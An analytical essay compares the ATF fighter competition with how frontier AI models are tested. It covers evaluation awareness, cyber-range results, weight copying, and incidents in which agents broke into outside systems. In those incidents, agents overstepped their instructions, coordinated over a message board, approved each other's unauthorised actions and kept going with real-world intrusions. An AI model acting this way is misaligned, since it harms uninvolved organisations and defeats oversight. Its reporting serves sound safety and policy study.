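The AI industry has a permanent flyoff in its public leaderboards, which give competing models the same questions and rank their scores, often within days of a release. On some leaderboards, users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Companies also announce new models with tables comparing their results with those of named rivals. Everyone can therefore see roughly how far ahead the leader is, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table above.

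A developer can also improve its ranking by entering more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on one popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. By the same best-of-n calculation, even if all 27 had been equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be expected to be about two standard errors too high. By contrast, each ATF team had two aircraft and a few months of flying, and had committed to its predictions beforehand.

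The pace of model releases leaves little room for a long contest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after it previewed the model's predecessor. Even a phase a tenth as long as Dem/Val would take five months. A company that entered alone could finish with a model its competitors had already overtaken, so it would have good reason to wait for them to enter too.

### Four awards and no contest

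The Pentagon has paid several AI developers in parallel, an arrangement that superficially resembles Dem/Val. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The awards were for developing national security uses of frontier AI, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

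The awards resemble the ATF contracts mostly in their contractual form. They paid for prototype applications of the companies' models, not for the models themselves, and did not make the models' public release depend on a test. The department announced no final round to choose a single winner. It had good reason not to want one, since an office can use several AI models at once far more easily than an air force can maintain several kinds of fighter. But without a final choice, the awards put little of the competitive pressure on the companies that the ATF's single prize had created.

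The ATF contracts covered much of what each team spent, and the government was the only possible buyer of the finished aircraft. For an AI company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, a $200 million government contract is modest, and the government is one customer among many. To set the terms of competition in AI, a government would have to offer much more money or use something other than money.

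### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another form of limited competition. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results in August. To allow the tests, the companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models for the testers.

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to provoke false statements, which reduced errors but also made the models less useful.

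The two AI companies had tested each other's models, as if Lockheed's pilots had made a few flights in Northrop's YF-23. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, but also a motive to exaggerate them. A company that has spent months adjusting its tests to its own model may also learn less when it runs them on another company's. Publishing both sets of results on the same day helped, because each company knew that the other was about to publish an assessment of it.

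The exercise could not inform a decision about release because the models were already on sale. Testing before release would be more useful, but each company would learn what its rival was about to launch, and in a close race that knowledge can lead both to cut corners. The ATF suggests a way to avoid this. An independent tester could run both companies' tests on both unreleased models and give each developer only its own results, so each would benefit from the other's skill at finding faults without learning how advanced the other's model was.

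### What antitrust law allows

AI companies that wanted limits like the ATF's would have to agree on them or have a government impose them. Agreements between competitors can be illegal in the United States, where section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the leading developers to hold back their best models for six months would look a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

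Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because courts must judge an agreement by its effect on competition and leave Congress to decide whether competition is good. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of joint safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay cleaner equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

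Cooperation on testing is legally much safer. Courts generally weigh the benefits of shared research and technical standards against any harm to competition, and a federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the damages that registered joint ventures can face. So developers can probably agree on how to measure hacking ability and tell each other about newly discovered flaws. An agreement on the score at which everyone must stop, or on when anyone may release a model, is harder to defend. The common limits on training that OpenAI called for in 2026 would also be harder to defend if the companies settled them among themselves.

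Governments can allow such agreements. The Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. European law gives more weight to public benefits. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. No court appears to have ruled on a safety pact between AI developers, so a company's lawyers would have to rely on cases from other fields, such as those on engineers, cars and washing machines.

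A limit imposed by a regulator or written into a customer's contract largely avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies are obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. Boeing, General Dynamics and Lockheed agreed to share the work on a fighter while they were still bidding against one another for it. In most industries, that would have drawn antitrust scrutiny from the Justice Department. The three companies could do it openly because the Air Force, the only customer the agreement could have harmed, had encouraged them to team up.

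## Whether a tested model behaves the same in use

Premise 4 is that the tested system resembles the one in service. If it doesn't, the test results will be of little use, even with a second team or a sealed prediction. The YF-22 and the F-22 differed, but both obeyed the same physics, and neither could detect that it was on a test flight. An AI model may act differently in use even when its developer releases the same file it tested. This can happen because users draw out abilities that the testers didn't, because the model recognised the test, or because conditions in use differ from those in the test.

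### Ability that a test misses

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time.

Computing power at run time is the easiest thing to add. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) it had used, up to 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. More computing power might have improved that result, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

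AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months. But the estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the most allowed for The Last Ones, and attackers who can pay for more tokens have no reason to stay within that limit.

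Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers sometimes report how many tasks a model solved at least once. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. For a criminal who needs to get in only once, this measure is more informative than an average success rate.

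*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference better tools can make on one task. To test new coding models without letting them touch real systems, the OpenAI researchers had an existing model, GPT-5.4, simulate the responses of real software. A judge, also built on GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick the real one.

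With no extra help, the simulation fooled the judge 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. With the same weights, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, where 50 would mean that the judge was guessing. Someone who had tested only the bare version would have concluded that the model was bad at a task it could do almost perfectly. But the task was harmless, and some of the gain came from giving the model answers to copy, so the gap for hacking or biology could be smaller or larger.

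People outside the labs do similar work after a release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency says attackers are faster and have lower costs largely because of widely available hacking frameworks, software that equips a model to run an attack. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The developers of those models could not have tested them with every framework written later.

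A sensible developer leaves a margin when it chooses safeguards. If extra effort has usually added 20 points to its models' scores, it should give a model that scores 35 per cent the safeguards planned for one that scores 55 per cent.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also checked how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from several standard tests, including alignment tests, which look for behaviour against the developer's intentions. They then asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as a test or real use, and had other monitors read the model's original reasoning.

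| | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The top row shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked, and it raises the subject unprompted much less often.

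AISI tried to find out what leads a model to recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3 per cent with one. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

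The researchers had their simulator re-create tasks from logs of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, a programming tool, so that they could judge the simulated surroundings separately from the tasks. When models were shown a real transcript beside a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation only 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The simulated surroundings were therefore convincing. But transcripts of the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than transcripts of real work did, so the tasks themselves must have aroused suspicion.

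Better simulation may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Few people ask a model to retrain its own replacement, so a model that knows this has good reason to be suspicious when someone does. Souly and colleagues point out, though, that the same request would also arouse suspicion in real use. A test can still be representative if the model is equally suspicious in both settings.

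The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this idea by comparing how often a new model voices suspicion in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, where the model sometimes remarked on the trick. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one technique for making tests more realistic clearly improved simulations of real tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 but not for the other models, so testers need to check realism again for each new model.

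### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such recognition in the internal activity of six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to build a probe, a formula that scores how test-like a new prompt appears to the model. In all six models, the best probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 70 per cent of the time.

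At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to what the model wrote in reply. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has not noticed a test. These results do not prove that the models secretly knew, because the test prompts also differed from ordinary conversation in style and subject, and the probe may have picked up some of those differences.

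The researchers then steered some of the models by adding the probe's pattern to each model's internal activity while it wrote. Steering towards "test" made the models voice more awareness of being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers did not measure whether it also made the models behave any better or worse.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether suppressing models' awareness of being tested made them show self-preserving behaviour more often, as it should if they were hiding a wish to preserve themselves during tests. It did not in either of the two models that the researchers steered. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33.2 per cent to 22.4 when they steered one way and to 27.0 when they steered the other. Since both directions lowered the rate, the steering may simply have disturbed the model, and its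 results varied a lot anyway.

The researchers did not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of awareness in 42.6 per cent of cases and self-preservation in only 12.7 per cent. Those figures could come from a model that behaves well in general or from one that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Williams and colleagues give a little evidence for concern, since their monitors judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated real use.

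Models can often recognise tests, but the evidence that recognition changes their conduct is thin and inconsistent. Even the possibility that it does makes a clean result less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers see a 10 per cent chance that a model would sabotage research in use. Their test has an 80 per cent chance of exposing such a model, and honest models always pass. If the model cannot recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of sabotage to 2.2 per cent. If a saboteur would recognise the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever it did, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.3 per cent. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator refused to judge the alignment of an Anthropic model for roughly this reason, because the model had too often voiced awareness of being tested.

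None of this applies when a model does something dangerous in a test. A model that breaks into a network during testing has shown that it can, although a model that fails might be hiding the ability.

### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that people or models can attack without harming anyone. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and spent five months on it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The NCSC reviewed the design.

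GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

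AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be, but other conditions made it harder.

| Condition in the test | In a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | On for the public, but not for a thief with the weights | Overstates what ordinary users can do |
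| No active defenders | Staff or software may notice and respond | Overstates success |
| Extra starting access | The attacker has to obtain it | Overstates success by an unknown amount |
| No human help | A skilled criminal can guide the model | Understates success |
| Strong network design | Many organisations neglect basic security | Understates success |

The result is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what would happen outside the test. It does show that both models can find and follow a route through a well-designed network without human help, when they start with some access and no one is looking for them. Anyone who obtained GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could use that ability for the price of a plane ticket.

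The test does not establish how often either model would get into a company that was monitoring its network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders stop it as soon as they detect it. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, an attack that always works on a network with no defenders would succeed 52 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent a step, it would succeed 19 per cent of the time. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so models had no incentive to avoid detection. A model with information about the defenders might act more cautiously. It could also attack many companies, so that some attacks might succeed even at a low success rate.

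The comparison between models is more reliable than any absolute figure. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and faced the same undefended network as its successors, those conditions cannot explain why it failed and they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests on real software, solving 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, so a perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that a model can break into every system.

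Real attacks have so far been less inventive. A week before AISI published its results, Martin reported the NCSC's finding that none of the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks were new. This does not refute the test, because most criminals did not have GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The NCSC itself treated Zero Energy as a warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). This was reasonable even though the real success rate is unknown, because organisations need a long time to repair their defences.

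### Developmental and operational testing

Military testers distinguish developmental from operational testing, and the distinction makes the limits of Zero Energy clearer. In developmental testing, engineers find out under controlled conditions whether a system works as designed and where it fails. They change one thing at a time and may switch off anything that interferes with the test. In operational testing, ordinary crews use equipment like the kind that will enter service, in realistic conditions and against people trying to beat them. A radar can pass every developmental test and still fail operationally because tired operators misread it or an opponent learns to jam it.

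All the YF-22's flights were developmental tests, and so was Zero Energy. AISI removed the safeguards to see what the model could do without them, just as an engine maker runs an engine on a stand. An operational test of the same danger would leave the safeguards on, put a security team on the network and give the model to people with the skills and patience of real criminals. Testers could do all of that on a test range, at extra cost. They have less freedom to use live systems, because models have already reached some by accident during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

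Defensive uses are easier to test operationally. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for errors in a staging version of their own research platform, a near-copy that engineers use to try out changes. They found a previously unknown flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. As in actual use, the staff had to decide which of the models' findings to believe.

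For everyday misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found a partial substitute for operational testing. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted the bad replies to estimate how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later compared the estimates with what happened. They applied the method to four OpenAI releases, using about 1.3 million conversations.

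When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly changed. Outsiders can also use the method by starting from a public collection of chats, but estimates made this way were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for those made from OpenAI's own data.

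Replaying old conversations cannot reveal what people will do with abilities that the earlier model lacked. A passed test also does not stay valid for ever. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions that AI agents weaken. An agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. The researchers recommend making narrower claims about what a system will do and stating the conditions under which the evidence expires. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by defence officials, similarly calls for repeated validation after a system enters service.

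### Errors that repetition removes

Defenders of AI testing can reply that AI tests are much easier to repeat and control than flight tests. The two YF-22s made 74 flights in all. At AISI's median cost, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would come to roughly $168,000, and a tester with enough computers could finish them in a few days. Testers can also return a model to exactly the same situation and change one detail, while a pilot can never repeat a flight in exactly the same air. Souly and colleagues, for example, kept a research task the same but varied whether the work would lead to the model's replacement.

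Repeating a test reduces chance error. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is at least 78 per cent. A thousand successes in a thousand runs would raise that lower bound to 99.7 per cent. AISI has published a tool that repeats each test only until its estimate is precise enough, so that testers don't waste money on unnecessary runs.

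But the answer would be precise only about Zero Energy. To learn about networks in general, testers need more networks, as a standard formula for sampling error shows:

error² = b² ÷ m + w² ÷ (m × n)

Here m is the number of networks, n is the number of runs on each, b is how much the model's success rate varies between networks, and w is how much results vary between runs on the same network. More runs per network shrink only the term containing n.

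Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average, with b at 30 percentage points and w at 40. Twelve runs on one network then give a typical error of 32 points, and a thousand runs only reduce it to 30. One run on each of 12 networks gives an error of 14 points. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs a few hundred dollars at most, but AISI needed five months to build the network. Repeating an AI test is therefore much easier than varying it, but inferring how a model will behave in real use depends on varied tests.

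Repeating a test also doesn't correct errors that are the same every time, such as those caused by an unrealistic environment. Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

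Repeating a test helps with evaluation awareness only if the model might fail to recognise it on another try. In the invented sabotage example, one test has an 8 per cent chance of exposing a saboteur. If recognition is a matter of luck each time, 50 tests raise that to 98 per cent, but if the model recognises the format, it will do so all 50 times. Retrying can even make matters worse. AISI's simulator could go back and try another approach when a model voiced suspicion, and the researchers warn that this may only make the suspicion harder to see.

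Enough repetition would eventually reveal very rare failures too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Testers would have to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and the sample would still have to include the kind of request that triggers it.

When a model works through a long task with hundreds of steps, each output becomes part of the next input, so a small early difference can send two runs in quite different directions. Richard and colleagues warn that testers cannot infer how much a model's long runs will vary from how much its single answers vary. Testers have to repeat the whole task, which takes 15 hours each time in the case of Zero Energy.

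## Copying, scaling and containment

Testers can repeat a 15-hour hacking task hundreds of times because a model is easy to copy. That ease of copying is also the main threat to premise 5, that a capability stays contained until someone decides to commit to it. The premise held for the fighter with almost no effort.

### Why a demonstrator was hard to copy

Each ATF team had two aircraft, and building more would have required a production line that did not exist. The first F-22 flew in September 1997, more than six years after the Air Force picked the winner. The Pentagon first planned to build 72 a year at peak production, then lowered that to 48. At that rate, 750 aircraft would have taken more than 15 years.

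Northrop finished the contest with two working aircraft and a design for the production version, but no one to pay for a factory. It also could not have sold a stealth fighter abroad without the US government's permission.

A thief would have gained even less from a YF-22. In the nearest historical case, the Soviet Union kept three B-29 bombers that made emergency landings in its Far East in 1944. Stalin put a large aircraft industry to work on an exact copy. Even with production aircraft to work from, the copy took about two years to fly and about two more to enter service. A stolen YF-22 would have been a much worse starting point because it had no combat electronics and an outdated shape.

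### Copying the weights

A model's weights fit in one file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 13 minutes. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.

The thief then needs computers with specialised chips, because a model has to sit in the chips' fast memory to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so a typical server with eight of them has just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A criminal group could rent such a server.

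One server can also run many agents at once. If it could run 50 (an invented figure), a thief who wanted 10,000 agents would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. A thief with a single server could therefore use a stolen model, but computing power would limit how widely.

The protection this gives depends on the danger. Running a service for millions of customers or a research programme with thousands of agents takes a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide. Breaking into a company may take very little computing power, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

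### Distillation and open weights

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

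DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a company can also distill a competitor's through a customer account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange held 1,000 tokens, they would total about 16 billion, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training. Distillation is a cheap way to add skill to a capable pre-trained model, but the copier still has to build that model first.

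Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers. A developer that keeps a model in closed testing prevents distillation until the first outside users get access, so premise 5 is less vulnerable to distillation than to theft.

Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its refusals. The developer can take the file off its own website but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

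The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. Its 2024 estimate, made by a different method, was about a year. The gap may be larger than benchmarks suggest, since developers tend to tune their models to well-known tests, but it is short enough to worry the leading companies. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI warns that open-source models will soon have comparable abilities.

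The lag between frontier and open-weight models limits how long a testing phase can keep a capability from the public. If open-weight models are six months behind, holding a model back for five months would keep the capability from the public for the whole period. Holding it back for 50 months, the length of Dem/Val, would do so for only the first six.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it uses the same lag whatever the leader does. Open-weight developers learn from released models, partly by distilling them, so if the leader delays a release, they should slow down too. Nobody knows by how much, and developers with good ideas of their own would not slow down at all.

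### Ten thousand copies

Lockheed would have had to build more aircraft and train more pilots to get more work out of the YF-22, while an AI developer only has to start more copies. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years of work in less than four days. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that many hours.

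An agent-year measures time spent, not how much an agent achieves in that time. A hundred agent-years in parallel are also worth less than one agent working for a century, because some steps have to wait for others. If N agents can divide a share p of a job between them, and the rest has to happen in order, the gain in speed is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

With 10,000 agents, a job that is 95 per cent divisible goes 20 times faster than with one, while a job that is 99.9 per cent divisible goes about 900 times faster. Looking for a security flaw is close to the second kind, because agents can try thousands of ideas separately and only one has to work.

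The number of available chips limits how many agents can run at once, and the developer has more chips than any thief is likely to get. If it trained the model on 50,000 chips, then at the invented rate of 50 agents for every eight chips, the same machines could run more than 300,000 agents on the day training ended. By comparison, the Air Force would have had to wait until the late 1990s for even a few F-22s.

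### What a test of one copy misses

Most evaluations examine one agent at a time. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone in the training runs and evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. But during a training run in May 2026, agents began leaving notes for each other in a shared system, and by July they were using it as a message board to divide up work, trade help and pass on instructions. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work had made them far more capable than any one agent working alone.

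The group also changed how its members behaved. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but it went ahead after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. A test of the first agent alone would have shown only that it stopped. Several other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data, but the break-in continued.

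Communication between agents can greatly increase the number that escape. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A tester who runs one agent 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no escape. If 1,000 agents run separately, one will escape on average. If they can tell each other what they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can use it, which raises the expected number of escapes to about 630.

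Testers can run agents in groups, but a small group may not behave like a large one. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. An outside tester is unlikely to have enough computing power to reproduce a developer's largest runs. The developer can watch those runs, but by then the agents are doing real work rather than being tested.

### Use inside the company

Unlike the YF-22, an unreleased model can do useful work, including writing code for its successor, while testers are still examining it. It does so on the company's network, where a mistake could expose the weights or weaken the safeguards.

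Some models are for internal use only and never reach a release decision. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not intend to release. The careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours found it worrying that the public and the government had no way of seeing such a model. A test required only before public release would not have applied to it.

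METR carried out an assessment inside frontier companies from February to March 2026. In May it catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours. Some did not happen in internal use, since METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also draws on METR's own evaluations. Of the rest, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. These counts reflect which companies publish incidents more than whose models behave worst. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

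A company can require a review before it uses a model internally, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. It can also stop internal use that has already begun. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had misbehaved during internal use, and that it had paused that use to build new safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the pause and the disclosure, but objected that better safeguards do not remove a model's tendency to get around its instructions.

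The argument for internal use is that it turns up problems that artificial tests miss. This supports starting with a few closely monitored users, as an air force would with a new aircraft, but it does not justify giving a model wide access before anyone has examined it.

### Harm done by tests

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many cases of misbehaving agents in 2026, but only those from training or evaluation show that testing itself can do harm. OpenAI began publishing regular reports in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Its disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini says one of them, involving a cryptocurrency wallet, happened during testing. In another, an automated grader scored the agent's work, which implies that the incident happened in training or evaluation.

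The best-known case outside the United States probably belongs here too. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent reached public and non-public files on a health statistics portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation activity. This suggests that the intrusion happened during training or evaluation, though Bot Mutiny is a small site that relies on other outlets.

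Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and the company added a fourth in September. All four happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the internet.

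| Incident | Setting | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Cybersecurity evaluation | Agents ran code on dozens of servers, took some private data and made some evaluation data public |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | Testing | Unauthorised payment from a wallet the testers had not supplied |
| OpenAI: hospital statistics | Probably training or evaluation | Unauthorised download of 24 years of hospital-bed data |
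| OpenAI: Medicare statistics | Probably training or evaluation | Access to non-public files |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Cybersecurity evaluation | Access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and deleted records |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity evaluation | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems and exposed a security company's database |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Cybersecurity evaluation | Break-in at an unrelated company, which the model ended when it concluded that the target was real |
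| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybersecurity evaluation | Break-ins at third parties |

The known damage was limited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data. But the incidents reached organisations that had not agreed to be part of a test and had no chance to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident also got into an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

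#### Why the tests were riskier than ordinary use

To find out the most a model can do, a tester switches off its safeguards, gives it a difficult task and lets it work for a long time. Each of these steps also makes an accident worse. When OpenAI re-created the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the original test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not find a legitimate answer, they kept looking for another way to get one.

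Scientific American described the testing itself as normal practice, but quoted Stephen Casper of Harvard, who was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions.

This can also happen when a company has misconfigured nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Testers connect a model to the internet to make a test realistic, as premise 4 requires, but more realistic tests are harder to contain.

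Anthropic's incidents also involved the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognize when it is being tested. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation, and in several runs it treated the real internet as part of the exercise.

In July Anthropic thought this made the incidents closer to an operational failure than to bad conduct by the models, but it changed its mind after rerunning the models from various points in the original transcripts. Mythos 5 mostly continued when it had stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. Its usual audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

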